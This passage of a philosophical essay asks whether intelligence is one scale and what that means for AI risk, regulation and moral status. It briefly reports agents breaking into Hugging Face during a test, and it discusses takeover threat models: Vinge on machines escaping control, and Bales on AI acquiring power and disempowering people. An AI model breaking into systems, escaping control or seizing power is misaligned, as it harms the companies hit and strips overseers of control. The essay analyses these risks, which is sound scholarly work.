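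An overall index can still serve as a warning. If abilities usually rise together, a jump in the index is a good reason to repeat the tests for dangerous capabilities early. A jump can also draw attention to dangers for which nobody has set a threshold.

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that realists and pluralists about intelligence assess AI risk differently. Realists, who think intelligence is one capacity, worry most about a superintelligent system that pursues its goals in every domain. They look for alignment methods (ways to get AI to act as people intend) that work for all systems, and favour rules based on general capability. Pluralists, who think there are many kinds of intelligence, worry about many separate problems, such as biased software in criminal justice, misinformation and lost jobs. They want different safeguards and rules for different uses. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge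 that the boundary isn't sharp, and many researchers take both sets of risks seriously.

This may accurately describe which worries tend to go together, but neither set of worries follows from a view about intelligence. OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, however people use it, but it covers one capability rather than intelligence in general. Oldenburg and colleagues give the EU AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach because it classifies risks by use. But the Act also has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it identifies partly by whether their training took more than 10^25 calculations.

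Someone who rejects the single scale has one less reason to worry, because they don't think machines are moving along a line on which superintelligence comes next after human intelligence. But they also can't say that a machine is safe because it is still below the human level. A machine that can't plan a holiday might be able to shut down a power station. Its weaknesses might make it easier to stop, but someone would have to test that.

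Taking over a society doesn't require being better at everything. In his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes Good's condition, which people often leave out, that an ultraintelligent machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge wrote that such a machine would be no more our tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. His comparison doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. People's language, weapons and large organisations are enough to control chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees are better at moving through trees.

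Narayanan and Kapoor's point that human power comes from tools is also a reason for concern, because a machine with the right tools might gain power without being more intelligent than people overall. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats power as having the means, such as money or control of computing technology, to pursue many different goals. He mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power, and asks whether people would then lose theirs. Whether AI systems will gain power and whether people would then lose it are separate questions, and we can't answer either with a score for intelligence.

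*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later explanation of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, says that gains in capability affect society through a long causal chain, and that risks arise when people deploy AI. This is a good reason to regulate how people use AI. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test, so a system can harm companies before anyone releases it as a product.

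Strong pluralism also makes danger harder to assess. Oldenburg and colleagues ask how we could tell whether a machine will become dangerous if we can't measure it in terms we understand. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily we may miss what it is doing. People who expect a dangerous machine to resemble a very clever person may ignore one that makes silly mistakes.

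### Moral status

Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain why a machine as intelligent as a person wouldn't necessarily deserve similar moral consideration, as some people think it would. If intelligence matters morally for its own sake, an AI system could deserve consideration even if its abilities are very unlike ours. But intelligence may matter only because it tends to accompany something else, such as sentience (the capacity to have experiences, including pain and pleasure) or membership in a moral community. An unfamiliar mind may be intelligent without having these.

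Among animals, clever behaviour is at least some evidence of a mind that can suffer. An octopus that opens a jar to get at a crab probably wants the crab, and has a nervous system that could support feelings. We know much less about whether a language model that explains how to open the jar wants anything. It learned from text written by people, who feel hunger, so it could describe hunger well without feeling it.

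The correlation could also fail in the other direction, with a sentient machine that does badly on every test of intelligence. Its low rank would be a poor reason to ignore its suffering. We already accept this for newborn babies, who do badly on most cognitive tests, and we don't think that pain matters more in adults who are more intelligent.

Some philosophers base moral status on the capacity to reason about how to act, rather than on sentience. That capacity is closer to intelligence, but a high overall score is not enough to establish that a machine has it, because the score could come mainly from knowledge and speed.

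It would help more to have the kind of evidence that Jonathan Birch and colleagues looked for in 2021, when they reviewed the case for sentience in crabs and octopuses for the British government. They checked, for example, whether the animals had pain receptors and whether they weighed the risk of injury against a reward. This is harder with AI, because a model may have learned from its training text how a creature in pain behaves. Researchers would probably have to study what happens inside the model as well as what it writes. Chalmers could set this problem aside in his argument about an intelligence explosion because he measured intelligence entirely through behaviour, and a machine that feels nothing could still transform the world.
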